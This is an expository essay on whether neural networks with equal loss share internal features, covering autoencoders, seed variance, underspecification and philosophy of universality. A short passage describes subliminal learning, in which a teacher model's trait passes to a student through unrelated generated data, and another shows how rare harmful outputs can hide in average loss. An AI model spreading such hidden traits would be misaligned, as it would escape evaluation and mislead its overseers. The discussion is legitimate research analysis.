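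In this example, however, the autoencoders would agree on the wrong features, because the network represents color and shape separately. Agreement between autoencoders therefore doesn't establish that their latents are the network's own features, and disagreement doesn't show that the network has no definite features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming they are a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

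### Features in different architectures

Autoencoders can still provide evidence about universality if researchers allow for this instability. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used them in *Towards Universality* to compare transformers with Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state. They report that most features are similar in the two models. This is a stricter test than comparing seeds, because the two architectures move information between tokens in very different ways.

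Wang and colleagues also compared induction circuits, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Curie". Mamba's circuit has a similar structure to the transformer's, except that Mamba writes the information about a token into its state at the position of the next token. They did not see this shift in transformers. Much as in the addition networks, the general structure is shared, but some details depend on the architecture.

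The finding that two architectures share most of their features is not comparable with the finding that two autoencoders on one network share only 30%, because each percentage depends on how researchers decide that two features match. In the example with colored shapes, the "red" latent of one autoencoder has a correlation of 0.58 with the "red square" latent of the other. Every latent has a counterpart if the threshold for a match is a correlation of 0.5, but none does if it is 0.7, although both autoencoders contain exactly the same information.

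The same problem affects work on more than two models, such as *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Researchers could address it by training several autoencoders on each language model and applying the same matching rule within and between models. If two autoencoders on one model share 30% of their features, and autoencoders on two different models also share about 30%, the comparison is no evidence that the models' features differ. A much lower share between models would be evidence of a real difference.

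## What models with the same loss can still do differently

Most users care about a model's outputs, whatever circuits produce them. Two models with the same loss often give similar outputs on typical inputs from the training distribution, but they can differ widely on unusual inputs, in skills that have little effect on the loss, and in how they respond to further training.

### Diffusion models that produce the same images

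A diffusion model is trained to estimate original images from copies with random noise added. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. If these steps involve no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image.

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared six U-Nets, which are mostly convolutional, and one transformer, all trained on CIFAR-10. Some of the models also differed in their training methods. Each model generated images from the same 10,000 samples of starting noise. The researchers counted two models' images from the same noise as a match if a copy-detection network rated their similarity above 0.6, where 1 is the maximum. Even the least similar pair of models matched about 70% of the time.

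This agreement has a mathematical explanation. The training loss is essentially a squared error, and a single function f* minimizes it. For each noisy image x, f*(x) is the average of all the originals that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Any other function f has the loss

loss(f) = loss(f*) + average of ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖².

If the mean squared errors of two models f and g each exceed the lowest possible value by ε, the average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² is at most 4ε. Two models with nearly the lowest loss must therefore give nearly the same outputs on typical inputs, even if their architectures and internal computations differ. Something similar holds for language models, because only the true next-token probabilities give the lowest loss.

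Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data for which they could calculate the best function. The trained network approached that function as the number of examples grew. They also trained a second model on images that a first model had generated, and the two models matched on 80% of noise samples.

Agreement between models also depended on the amount of training data. With very few training images, the models agreed because they had all memorized the same images. Agreement was lower for datasets of intermediate size and recovered on large datasets, where the models produced new images.

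Generative adversarial networks (GANs), another kind of image generator, did not show this agreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GANs fail to capture the true distribution of images. But even GANs that captured it perfectly could disagree, because their training objective depends only on the distribution of the images they generate. Rotating the noise vector before it enters a GAN leaves that distribution unchanged but changes which image each noise sample produces. The agreement between diffusion models therefore depends on their loss function.

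Agreement between U-Nets and transformers also dropped noticeably when the researchers used the diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, though models of the same design still agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The method may give the networks inputs unlike those in training, and it uses the derivatives of their outputs as well as the outputs themselves. The bound of 4ε covers neither case, since it limits only the average difference between outputs on the training distribution.

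### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two accurate language models agree on most questions because both are right, so their wrong answers are a better test of whether they behave alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using two large collections of multiple-choice results.

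| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, agreement between two models was about 7 percentage points higher if they shared a developer and about 8 points higher if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. In the Helm regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74%.

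Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option. Let c_obs be the chance that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Let c_exp be the value expected from two independent models with the same average probabilities on the correct answer. The measure is

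κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Independent models would both pick the correct option with probability 0.49 and the same wrong option with probability 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.03, so the expected agreement c_exp is 0.52. If the observed agreement c_obs is 0.76, then κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

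Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average error similarity (κ) rose with accuracy. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse. The Mamba result supports the idea that architecture matters little for behavior, though less directly than a controlled comparison on the same training data would.

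Part of the agreement may come from the questions. The baseline used by Kim and colleagues assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true of a well-designed exam. Mistakes in the answer key could also make agreement appear to rise with accuracy. If the key were wrong on 5% of questions, and models answered those questions correctly, those questions would account for half the apparent errors of a model that scores 90% but an eighth of those of a model that scores 60%. Both studies also rank models by benchmark accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about models with equal loss.

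Shared errors can make voting among models less useful, whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

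### Identical training with different seeds

Models with the same architecture and dataset that differ only in their random seed provide a cleaner test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

The seeds had nearly the same accuracy but often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With four equally common answers, this would mean that two seeds gave the same answer to about 62% of questions.

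Agreement between the answers of models trained with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to 0.5 by around step 10,000, while the models were still improving. Small models may be a special case, since they perform no better than chance on several of the harder tests. Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, were also outliers in accuracy, and only these two had sudden spikes in their loss.

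### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

Researchers knew about much larger differences between seeds before the current generation of language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from one copy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task) in 100 separate runs. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

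The 100 models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. A second test was designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but the second sentence contains only words from the first. A model that answers "yes" whenever the words overlap will get this wrong.

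Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. The standard test contained too few of these sentences to show which models relied more on the shortcut.

The difference in behavior, which the standard test had missed, was visible in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The models that relied on word overlap and those that used sentence structure lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

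Smaller differences between seeds need more caution. Unlike a range from 0% to 66%, a gap of one point can be mostly chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences in quality from luck on a particular set of test examples. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on another task, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated real variation was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation was real.

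### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure does not favor the model that will also work on data from other distributions.

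Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects b others per day at first and stays infectious for T days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate b − 1/T, so we can estimate only this difference from early data. The rate is 0.2 per day both when b = 0.3 and T = 10 and when b = 0.7 and T = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and only about 5% in the second.

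In a theory of very wide networks with random, untrained neurons and a trained output layer, two networks with different random weights have the same error on the training distribution, but the functions they compute are nearly as unrelated as that error allows. D'Amour and colleagues calculated a small shift in the inputs that tripled the error of one network and hardly affected the other. The average error of such a network is perfectly predictable, but the shifts that harm it depend on its random weights.

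They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| The same photographs, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on the standard photographs poorly predicted which copies would do best on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a harder test, the copies had similar accuracy, but two copies disagreed on 51% of images, compared with 16% of standard ones. Even overall accuracy on the harder test would therefore hide much of the variation. Larger classifiers trained on far more images disagreed less, but still more often on ObjectNet (25%) than on standard images (6%).

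Underspecification can also affect social biases. The group fine-tuned BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how strongly each model associated professions with men or women. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

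### Capabilities that appear in only some runs

The models in these examples differ on new kinds of input. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied emergence, in which performance on a task stays low as models grow and then suddenly jumps. It found that whether a model acquires a skill at all can depend on the random seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing. The share in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size.

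This can make a smooth trend look like a sudden jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. If the share of successful runs rises from 30% to 70% as models get larger, the average score rises from about 31% to 65%. But no single run scores near those averages, so someone who trains one model at each size may see the score jump from 5% to 90%.

Another experiment tested whether transformers learn a rule of English grammar. Turning "the dog that can bark will sleep" into a question requires moving "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main verb. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, here "can". The training examples fitted both rules. Of 80 six-layer transformers trained with different seeds, most followed the correct rule on every test sentence, while some followed it on none. Three-layer transformers mostly scored around 70% and applied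 neither rule consistently.

The researchers also worked with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. To avoid training it from scratch, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values for each of 80 runs, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored close to 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A version with three times as many parameters learned the format in every run.

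The loss on the training text did not fall into two such clusters. Its distribution across the 80 seeds was smooth and had a single peak. The clusters in accuracy also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the multiple-choice questions, so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not create them.

Resetting two layers only imitates a full training run, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides evidence from complete runs, using ten seeds of Pythia models at each of five sizes. Capabilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when the model learned the attention patterns the task requires. The loss gives little warning of such a change, but researchers can look for the attention patterns inside a model.

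Zhao and colleagues suggest that forecasts should predict both how likely a run is to succeed and how well it will perform if it does. The probability of success may follow a regular law even when individual outcomes do not. However, measuring it takes many runs at each model size, and developers cannot afford to train their largest models repeatedly.

### A trait passed on through unrelated data

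Random initial weights can still matter after training, although one would expect training to erase their influence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one such case, called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generated unrelated text, such as continuations of number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student model on that text. The student sometimes acquired the trait and named the cat as its favorite animal.

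The trait passes mainly when teacher and student share an initialization. A short calculation shows why this might be, for a simplified case in which the trait comes from a small change d in the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for some input and at the shared starting point. The change d alters the teacher's outputs by approximately Jd. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to imitate those outputs, its weights change by

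s = η JᵀJd,

where η is the learning rate. The product of the two changes is

d · s = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. The student's weights therefore cannot move against the teacher's change, whatever the input is. If d is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, the student's step will strengthen the trait too or leave it unchanged, to a first approximation. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so the product can have either sign.

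Two students could learn to predict the number sequences equally well, but only the one that shares the teacher's starting point would be likely to acquire the trait. Comparing their losses on the numbers would not reveal this difference.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in an open Qwen model, and another group found it in a Gemma model. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outside researchers cannot easily test the LoRA explanation on the GPT models.

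### Equal outputs and different responses to change

Even two networks with identical outputs on every input can respond differently when someone perturbs their weights. Kumar and colleagues compare two such networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), and propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles what should be one concept with several separate, redundant pieces, and entangled if changing one behavior also changes others that should be independent of it.

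Networks with equal outputs can differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. An example is the tiny networks that add two numbers and divide by √2, whose output depends on the sum w₀ + w₁. In the network with w₀ = 0.71 and w₁ = 0, increasing the size of w₀ by 10% raises the output by 10%. In the equivalent network with w₀ = −4.29 and w₁ = 5, the same change lowers the output by about 61%, because the sum is a small difference between two large numbers.

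*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as two representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. This matters in practice because fine-tuning changes the weights, so two models with the same outputs could respond differently to the same additional training. How often this happens in large language models is an open question. Kumar and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and small networks with matched outputs are much easier to construct than large ones.

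### Behaviors too rare to affect the average

A model's loss can also hide behavior that would be obvious to anyone who saw it. Suppose that a model responds normally to almost everything but produces something harmful on one input in 100,000. Suppose too that this response raises the loss on that input by 10, several times the typical loss of a language model. The average loss then rises by

10/100,000 = 0.0001.

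For comparison, Chen and colleagues predicted the loss of their largest grown model with an error of 0.03, which is 300 times as large. A model could give the harmful response on about one input in 330 and its loss would still be within that error. Even if the loss matched the prediction exactly, the model could still give harmful responses, because a slight improvement on ordinary inputs could cancel the increase from the harmful responses.

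Measuring the loss more precisely is an inefficient way to find a behavior that occurs on one input in 100,000. If the loss varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 1, an average over n inputs has a standard error of about 1/√n, so reducing that error to 0.0001 would take 100 million inputs. A reader would need to check the outputs for only about 300,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, if they could recognize it. A service that handles ten million requests a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

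The bound for diffusion models weakens in the same way. If the average squared difference between two models is at most 4ε, it can still be as large as 4ε/p on a fraction p of inputs. For one input in 100,000, that is 100,000 times the overall average.

Simon and colleagues write that the emerging theory of deep learning mainly describes coarse aggregate statistics and favors accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. That is sensible for a theory of training, but a rare harmful response is a worst-case problem. If the inputs that trigger it never occur in the test data, it does not affect the test loss.

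## Whether universality justifies leaving microstructure unstudied

If networks with different internal workings obey the same large-scale laws, it is tempting to conclude that researchers can study the laws and ignore the workings. The argument has three steps:

1. Some large-scale behavior is the same across models whose insides differ.
2. So the insides do not explain that behavior.
3. So researchers can study that behavior without studying the insides.

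Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument about fluids and magnets since 2000, when Robert Batterman asked what explains universality near critical points. Their debate is useful here because they largely agree about the physics but disagree about what it implies.

### Whether the insides differ

Some large-scale quantities are nearly the same across models. For example, copies of an image classifier trained with different random seeds had almost equal accuracy on standard photographs, and replacing four parts of a transformer with older versions hardly changed its scaling exponent.

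It is harder to show that models with equal loss differ internally in a way that matters. Two training runs produce different weights, but renumbering the neurons in a layer also changes the weights, and it leaves the computation the same. If two models contain the same features and circuits in a different order, their equal loss shows only that the order doesn't matter. Networks that successfully learn modular addition all give the same answers, so researchers had to study their internals to find out how much their methods differed. The argument for leaving microstructure unstudied therefore depends on someone having already studied it in at least a few models.

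Equal loss at one size is also weaker evidence than a shared scaling law. Two architectures with different exponents can have loss curves that cross, and their losses are equal at the crossing point.

### What explains a shared pattern

Philosophers call a higher-level property multiply realizable when many different lower-level arrangements can produce it. Pain is a common example, since animals with very different nervous systems may feel it. *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* treats "universality" in physics as a technical name for the same phenomenon, and describes Batterman's 2000 work as an influential attempt to explain it.

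*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* recounts Batterman's distinction between two questions that people ask in the same words. Someone who asks why a strut buckled may want the causal history of that strut, such as a flaw in its metal, or may want to know why struts in general buckle at a critical load. A flaw in one strut doesn't explain the general pattern, because other struts buckle without it.

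The weights of one network may explain why it gave a particular answer, but they cannot explain why hundreds of networks with other weights follow the same loss curve. The details that vary between networks therefore do not explain what the networks share, though they may still explain what a single network does. Any internal structure the networks have in common may explain the shared pattern.

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, adds that universality implies a kind of stability, because the behavior survives changes to the details, and argues that this stability also needs an explanation. If he is right, the discovery that many architectures follow one law raises a question about their internal workings that the discovery itself does not answer.

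### A caricature of a fluid

Scientists often learn about a real system from a model that looks nothing like it. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, ask how such a model can explain anything. Their main example is a lattice gas, in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid by a simple rule. Averaged over many particles, their motion resembles the flow of a real liquid. In a pipe, for instance, the flow is fastest in the middle, and its speed falls towards the walls in the shape of a parabola.

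Batterman and Rice deny that the lattice gas explains this flow because it has features in common with water. In their view, it explains the flow because a renormalization group (RG) calculation shows that the differences between the grid and the water are irrelevant to it. The calculation answers three questions:

- why the features they share (locality, conservation and symmetry) are necessary for the behavior;
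- why the remaining details are irrelevant;
- why such different systems have those features in common.

In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), the philosopher Marc Lange objected that if the grid explains the water because both belong to one universality class, then the water should explain the grid equally well, and no scientist explains things in that direction. He also argued that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so the account may become the kind of common-features explanation that Batterman and Rice reject. Finally, he saw no reason why an explanation that appeals to a symmetry must also explain why the symmetry holds.

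*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by pointing out that they set out to explain why a whole class of systems behaves alike, so neither the grid nor the water has to explain the other. This answers the worry about direction well. The objection about common features is harder to dismiss, and Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, also defends the view that RG explanations work by identifying properties that very different systems share.

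The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the argument about networks, because neither view gives a reason to ignore the microscopic level before anyone has examined it. Batterman and Rice require a demonstration that the details are irrelevant, while Lange and Reutlinger appeal to what the systems have in common.

Current explanations of scaling laws support this reading. Liu and colleagues explain the effect of width by overlapping feature directions and the effect of depth by similar middle layers. Both are facts about the internal structure of language models. If these explanations are right, that structure explains the shared law, even though the models' individual weights differ.

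Lange's point about incomplete explanations still helps someone who wants to work only with large-scale laws. A scaling law can explain why a bigger model has a lower loss even if the exponent is unexplained. The defense of Batterman and Rice also contains a reply to this, which is that without an account of why the details are irrelevant, nobody knows whether a match between a simple model and a real system is a coincidence, or how far it extends.

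The one-layer network behind the one-third law has the same exponent as the Pythia language models, but without weight decay its logits behave differently from theirs late in training. Until someone shows that this and other differences don't affect the exponent, the network is a promising simplified model but not yet an explanation in Batterman and Rice's sense.

### Tracing universality back to molecules

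Batterman also holds that RG explanations are not derivations from the bottom up, partly because a fixed point requires an infinite correlation length, which no finite sample has. If he is right, even a complete study of the molecules would not yield the explanation, and the case for macroscopic study would be considerably stronger.

Franklin (2019) disagrees in *Universality Reduced*. He argues that the renormalization group explanation depends on scale invariance, the property of looking the same at every scale, and that physicists can explain this property in terms of molecules.

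A power law is scale-invariant. The function (r/r₀)^η changes by a factor of 4^|η| between r₀/2 and 2r₀, and by the same factor between 5r₀ and 20r₀. By contrast, the exponential function exp(r/r₀) grows by a factor of about 4.5 over the first range and about 3.3 million over the second.

A fluid at its critical point is scale-invariant because bubbles of all sizes form in it. At that point, turning liquid into vapor takes no extra energy and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, so nothing prevents a bubble from growing. In some fluids, the bubbles scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky. A real sample is scale-invariant only over a limited range of lengths, so Franklin regards the infinite correlation length as an approximation that makes the mathematics manageable.

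He asks that each dependency in the higher-level explanation follow from a lower-level one, and that the lower level justify whatever the higher one leaves out. He does not conclude that physicists should replace the RG explanation with one about molecules. Higher-level explanations are simpler, more robust and more widely applicable.

Scaling laws for networks meet these conditions only in part. The reducible loss is scale-free in the same sense as Franklin's power law. With an exponent of 1/3, eight times as many parameters halve the size term, whether the model started with ten million parameters or ten billion. But researchers have not agreed on an internal process that explains this behavior, as the bubbles explain Franklin's power law. A physicist who understands the bubbles can predict when the power law will stop working, for example when the sample is too small to hold the larger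 ones, but someone who extends a fitted loss curve has no comparable way to predict when it will fail.

Franklin also notes that details can become irrelevant for different reasons in different systems. Two architectures might therefore share an exponent but not the mechanism behind it, and an explanation that works for one would need to be checked separately in the other.

### What it takes to show that a detail is irrelevant

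The philosopher James Woodward has given a definition of irrelevance that researchers can apply to networks directly. He introduced it in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) and developed it in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), his comments on a book by Batterman. Let U be a set of upper-level variables, L a set of lower-level variables, and E the thing to explain. Suppose that changes in U and changes in L can both affect E. Then L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if

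E(U, L) = E(U, L′)

for all values L and L′ that are compatible with U. In other words, once the upper-level variables are fixed, further changes to the details make no difference.

In a flowing liquid, U includes the pressure, density and velocity at each point. Given these, the behavior of individual molecules makes no further difference to the large-scale flow. The equations of fluid flow still need a few numbers that depend on the molecules, such as the viscosity, but their form stays the same. The classical theory of dilute gases fails more seriously. It accounts for many of their properties but gets their specific heats wrong, and correcting this takes quantum mechanics. Woodward concludes that whether a theory can do without lower-level information is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to explain. *Autonomy generalised* likewise allows some lower-level details to matter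 while others do not.

For a network, U could be the architecture, size, data and training recipe, and L the particular weights that a seed produces. If E is accuracy on a standard test, L is often close to irrelevant. For the same models, L can be decisive if E is accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where the 100 BERT models scored from 0% to 66%.

The definition does not specify which upper-level variables to choose. Woodward observes that the RG identifies them for certain problems in physics. In Franklin's account of the calculation, a physicist writes down a formula for the system's energy, including the terms that distinguish this system from others, and then applies the coarse-graining to see which terms shrink. The calculation can show that a term is irrelevant only if the physicist included it in the formula.

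The alternative to calculation is an experiment that varies the details and measures the result. The simplest version is to train with a new seed, which changes almost every weight at once and doesn't require understanding the weights. For large trained networks, such experiments provide better evidence than any existing calculation.

Repeated runs with different seeds have two weaknesses. First, a small set of runs can miss rare properties. If one run in 25 has some unusual property, a set of ten runs will miss it about two-thirds of the time, since 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. Second, changing the seed does not vary what all the runs have in common. To test whether a shared feature matters, a researcher has to find it, remove it and measure what changes, which requires examining the network's internals.

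However, a physicist who calculates a magnet's critical exponents needs the rule by which neighboring spins interact, but not a record of which spins point up in a given piece of iron. Similarly, a successful theory of training would start from the architecture, the data and the rule for updating the weights, and would not need a map of the circuits in any one trained model. If such a theory showed that those circuits are irrelevant to the loss, researchers could ignore them when studying the loss.

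Even then, some structure between the weights and the loss could matter. Woodward suggests, though he says he is speculating, that theories of complex systems may depend on middle-level structures such as patterns of connection. Superposition may be one such structure. It does not determine any single weight, but in the small networks that Liu and colleagues studied, the exponent depended on whether superposition was weak or strong.

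### Learning mechanics

The most developed program for studying networks through large-scale laws is what Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics. They want a mathematical theory of training that makes quantitative predictions about aggregate properties, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following each molecule.

Simon and colleagues begin by noting that engineers write the equations of deep learning themselves and can record every weight, activation and gradient, whereas scientists studying many other complex systems have to infer the governing equations from observations. Networks are still hard to understand because millions or billions of parameters interact in ways that depend on complicated data. More detail does not help much, and Simon and colleagues compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. Physics made progress in similar situations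 by choosing a coarser description and testing its predictions.

They also point to practical results, such as scaling laws that help developers divide compute between model size and data, and methods for choosing a large model's hyperparameters by tuning a small one. The goals they list for a more mature theory are rigorous foundations for safety work and tools for designing datasets.

None of this is a reason to leave microstructure unstudied. Simon and colleagues want the theory to start from first principles, and accept assumptions about weights or performance only as temporary aids that the theory must eventually explain. They also want it to describe hidden representations and final weights together with the training process. This is close to Franklin's position that the higher-level theory is worth having for its own sake but its connections to the lower level can be traced.

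They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. The study of what models do could be a third level, comparable to psychology. On this view, a law for the loss doesn't compete with a description of a circuit, just as the theory of gases doesn't compete with anatomy.

The program's weakness is that its central derivations are missing for realistic networks, so it has yet to show that circuits are irrelevant to a large language model's loss. Simon and colleagues do say that the theory should be explicit about where it breaks down. A macroscopic theory with known limits would be much safer to use than a fitted curve whose limits are unknown.

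### Studying behavior from the top down

Holtzman and colleagues (2023) and Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) hold that researchers can best study complex systems from the top down. One can make a good case for this position without appealing to universality.

One argument for leaving microstructure unstudied is that people can only use theories simple enough to understand. Neuroscientists know a great deal about synapses and neurotransmitters, but a theory of human choice that included all of it would be too complicated to use. Woodward remarks that large-scale theories of such systems are possible only if much of the detail turns out to be irrelevant. People who have to decide whether to release a language model cannot wait for a finished account of its circuits, just as psychologists could not wait for a finished account of the brain.

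Circuit research strengthens the case for leaving microstructure unstudied. Teams that studied the same small permutation networks published conflicting descriptions of how they work, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find largely different features. For now, a list of what a model does under many conditions may be more reliable than a disputed account of how it does it.

This argument supports starting with behavior, but it shows only that the insides are hard to use, not that they are irrelevant, and better tools could make them easier to use. Woodward also warns that success in fluid mechanics does not automatically carry over to other complex systems, and he leaves open the possibility that the search for a self-sufficient large-scale theory is hopeless in some fields. A researcher working from the top down can also study a network's insides, starting with patterns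 of activation across a whole layer and looking at smaller parts only when those patterns leave something unexplained.

### The same word in defense of circuit research

Circuit researchers, by contrast, use "universality" to mean that the same features and circuits recur across networks, and they see this as a reason to study microstructure. If features and circuits do recur, findings from a detailed study of one network also apply to many others, which makes the slow, laborious work worthwhile.

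The value of studying one network's microstructure depends on the fraction of findings that carry over to other networks. Suppose there are 20 networks and researchers can study only one. If 90% of what they learn applies to each of the others, they gain as much as from studying about 18 networks separately. If only 5% applies, they gain as much as from studying two. The measurements so far are consistent with very different fractions, from the few neurons that GPT-2 models share across seeds to the many features that a transformer shares with Mamba.

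Researchers would still save work if microstructure recurred only partly across networks. For example, the permutation networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied used sets of matrices from a short list, so someone studying a new network of this kind knows what to look for, though they still have to check.

If the same circuits do not recur across models, circuit research takes more work but is not necessarily less important. Researchers cannot learn how a model with an unusual mechanism behaves by studying other models, so people who depend on that model have more reason to examine it. Recurrence therefore affects how much work circuit research takes, but the need for the research depends on the question one wants to answer.

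Circuit descriptions can also leave out factors outside the circuit. Woodward gives the example of cancer, where genes matter but the stiffness of the surrounding tissue also affects how a tumor grows, so a theory that covers only genes will fail. Similarly, a description of a circuit does not include how often users will supply the inputs that activate it.

### Forecasting loss and choosing hyperparameters

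Woodward's definition helps sort the questions people ask about large models. For each question, researchers need upper-level facts that, once fixed, make the remaining details irrelevant.

| What one wants to know | Upper-level facts to hold fixed | Can one ignore the insides? |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss of a larger model | Architecture, data, training recipe | Yes, within the tested range |
| Good hyperparameters for a larger model | Architecture, and which of its dimensions grow | Yes, if the transfer rule covers those dimensions |
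| Average score over many tasks | The same, and perhaps the loss | Doubtful |
| Rare or seed-dependent behavior | None known | No |
| How a model produced an answer | None, since the question is about the insides | No |

Forecasting loss is the clearest success of leaving microstructure unstudied. Chen and colleagues closely predicted the loss of their largest grown model without examining any circuits. But they fitted the curve to smaller models of the same architecture. The method would work equally well if every architecture had its own exponent, so it does not rely on universality across architectures.

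Universality would reduce the number of training runs needed for such forecasts. If a new architecture were known to share the exponent a and the irreducible loss E, one trained model would be enough to find its coefficient, since A = (L − E)N^a when data are plentiful. This shortcut could introduce errors if the disputed differences in exponents are real. Chen and colleagues measured 0.1168 for their grown model and 0.1113 for the standard transformer. Using the standard exponent for the grown model would overestimate its reducible loss by about 4% after a thousandfold increase in compute. That is a small error in the loss, but because the exponent is so small, making up the difference would take nearly 40% more compute.

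Hyperparameter transfer shows how little microscopic information a calculation may need. Consider a neuron with m inputs, each of size about 1. Before training, its weights are independent, so their contributions partly cancel and the total grows only as √m. During training, the weight changes all push the output in the direction that lowers the loss, so their effects add up. An optimizer such as Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step, so the neuron's total input changes by about ηm. Keeping this change the same in wider networks requires η to shrink as 1/m. A developer who tunes a model of width 256 and then trains one of width 4,096 should divide the learning rate for these weights by 16.

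Simon and colleagues cite a scheme called μP, which rests on calculations of this kind, as an example of how theorists can separate hyperparameters from the rest of training. The calculation deals with weights and neurons, but not with what any neuron has learned. It starts from the details and shows which of them a practitioner can ignore. It covers only changes in width, so a model that also becomes deeper needs a further calculation or an experiment.

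### Average capabilities

A benchmark score is an average, like the loss, but whether it is as predictable depends on how the skills behind it vary between runs.

Suppose a benchmark tests skills that each run acquires with probability 1/2. A run scores 90% on a skill's questions if it has acquired the skill and 5% otherwise. With one skill, the standard deviation of the score between runs is half the difference, or 42.5 points. With 100 independent skills, it falls to 42.5/√100 ≈ 4 points, so a forecast of the average score across skills would be fairly accurate even though nobody could predict whether a run would acquire any particular skill.

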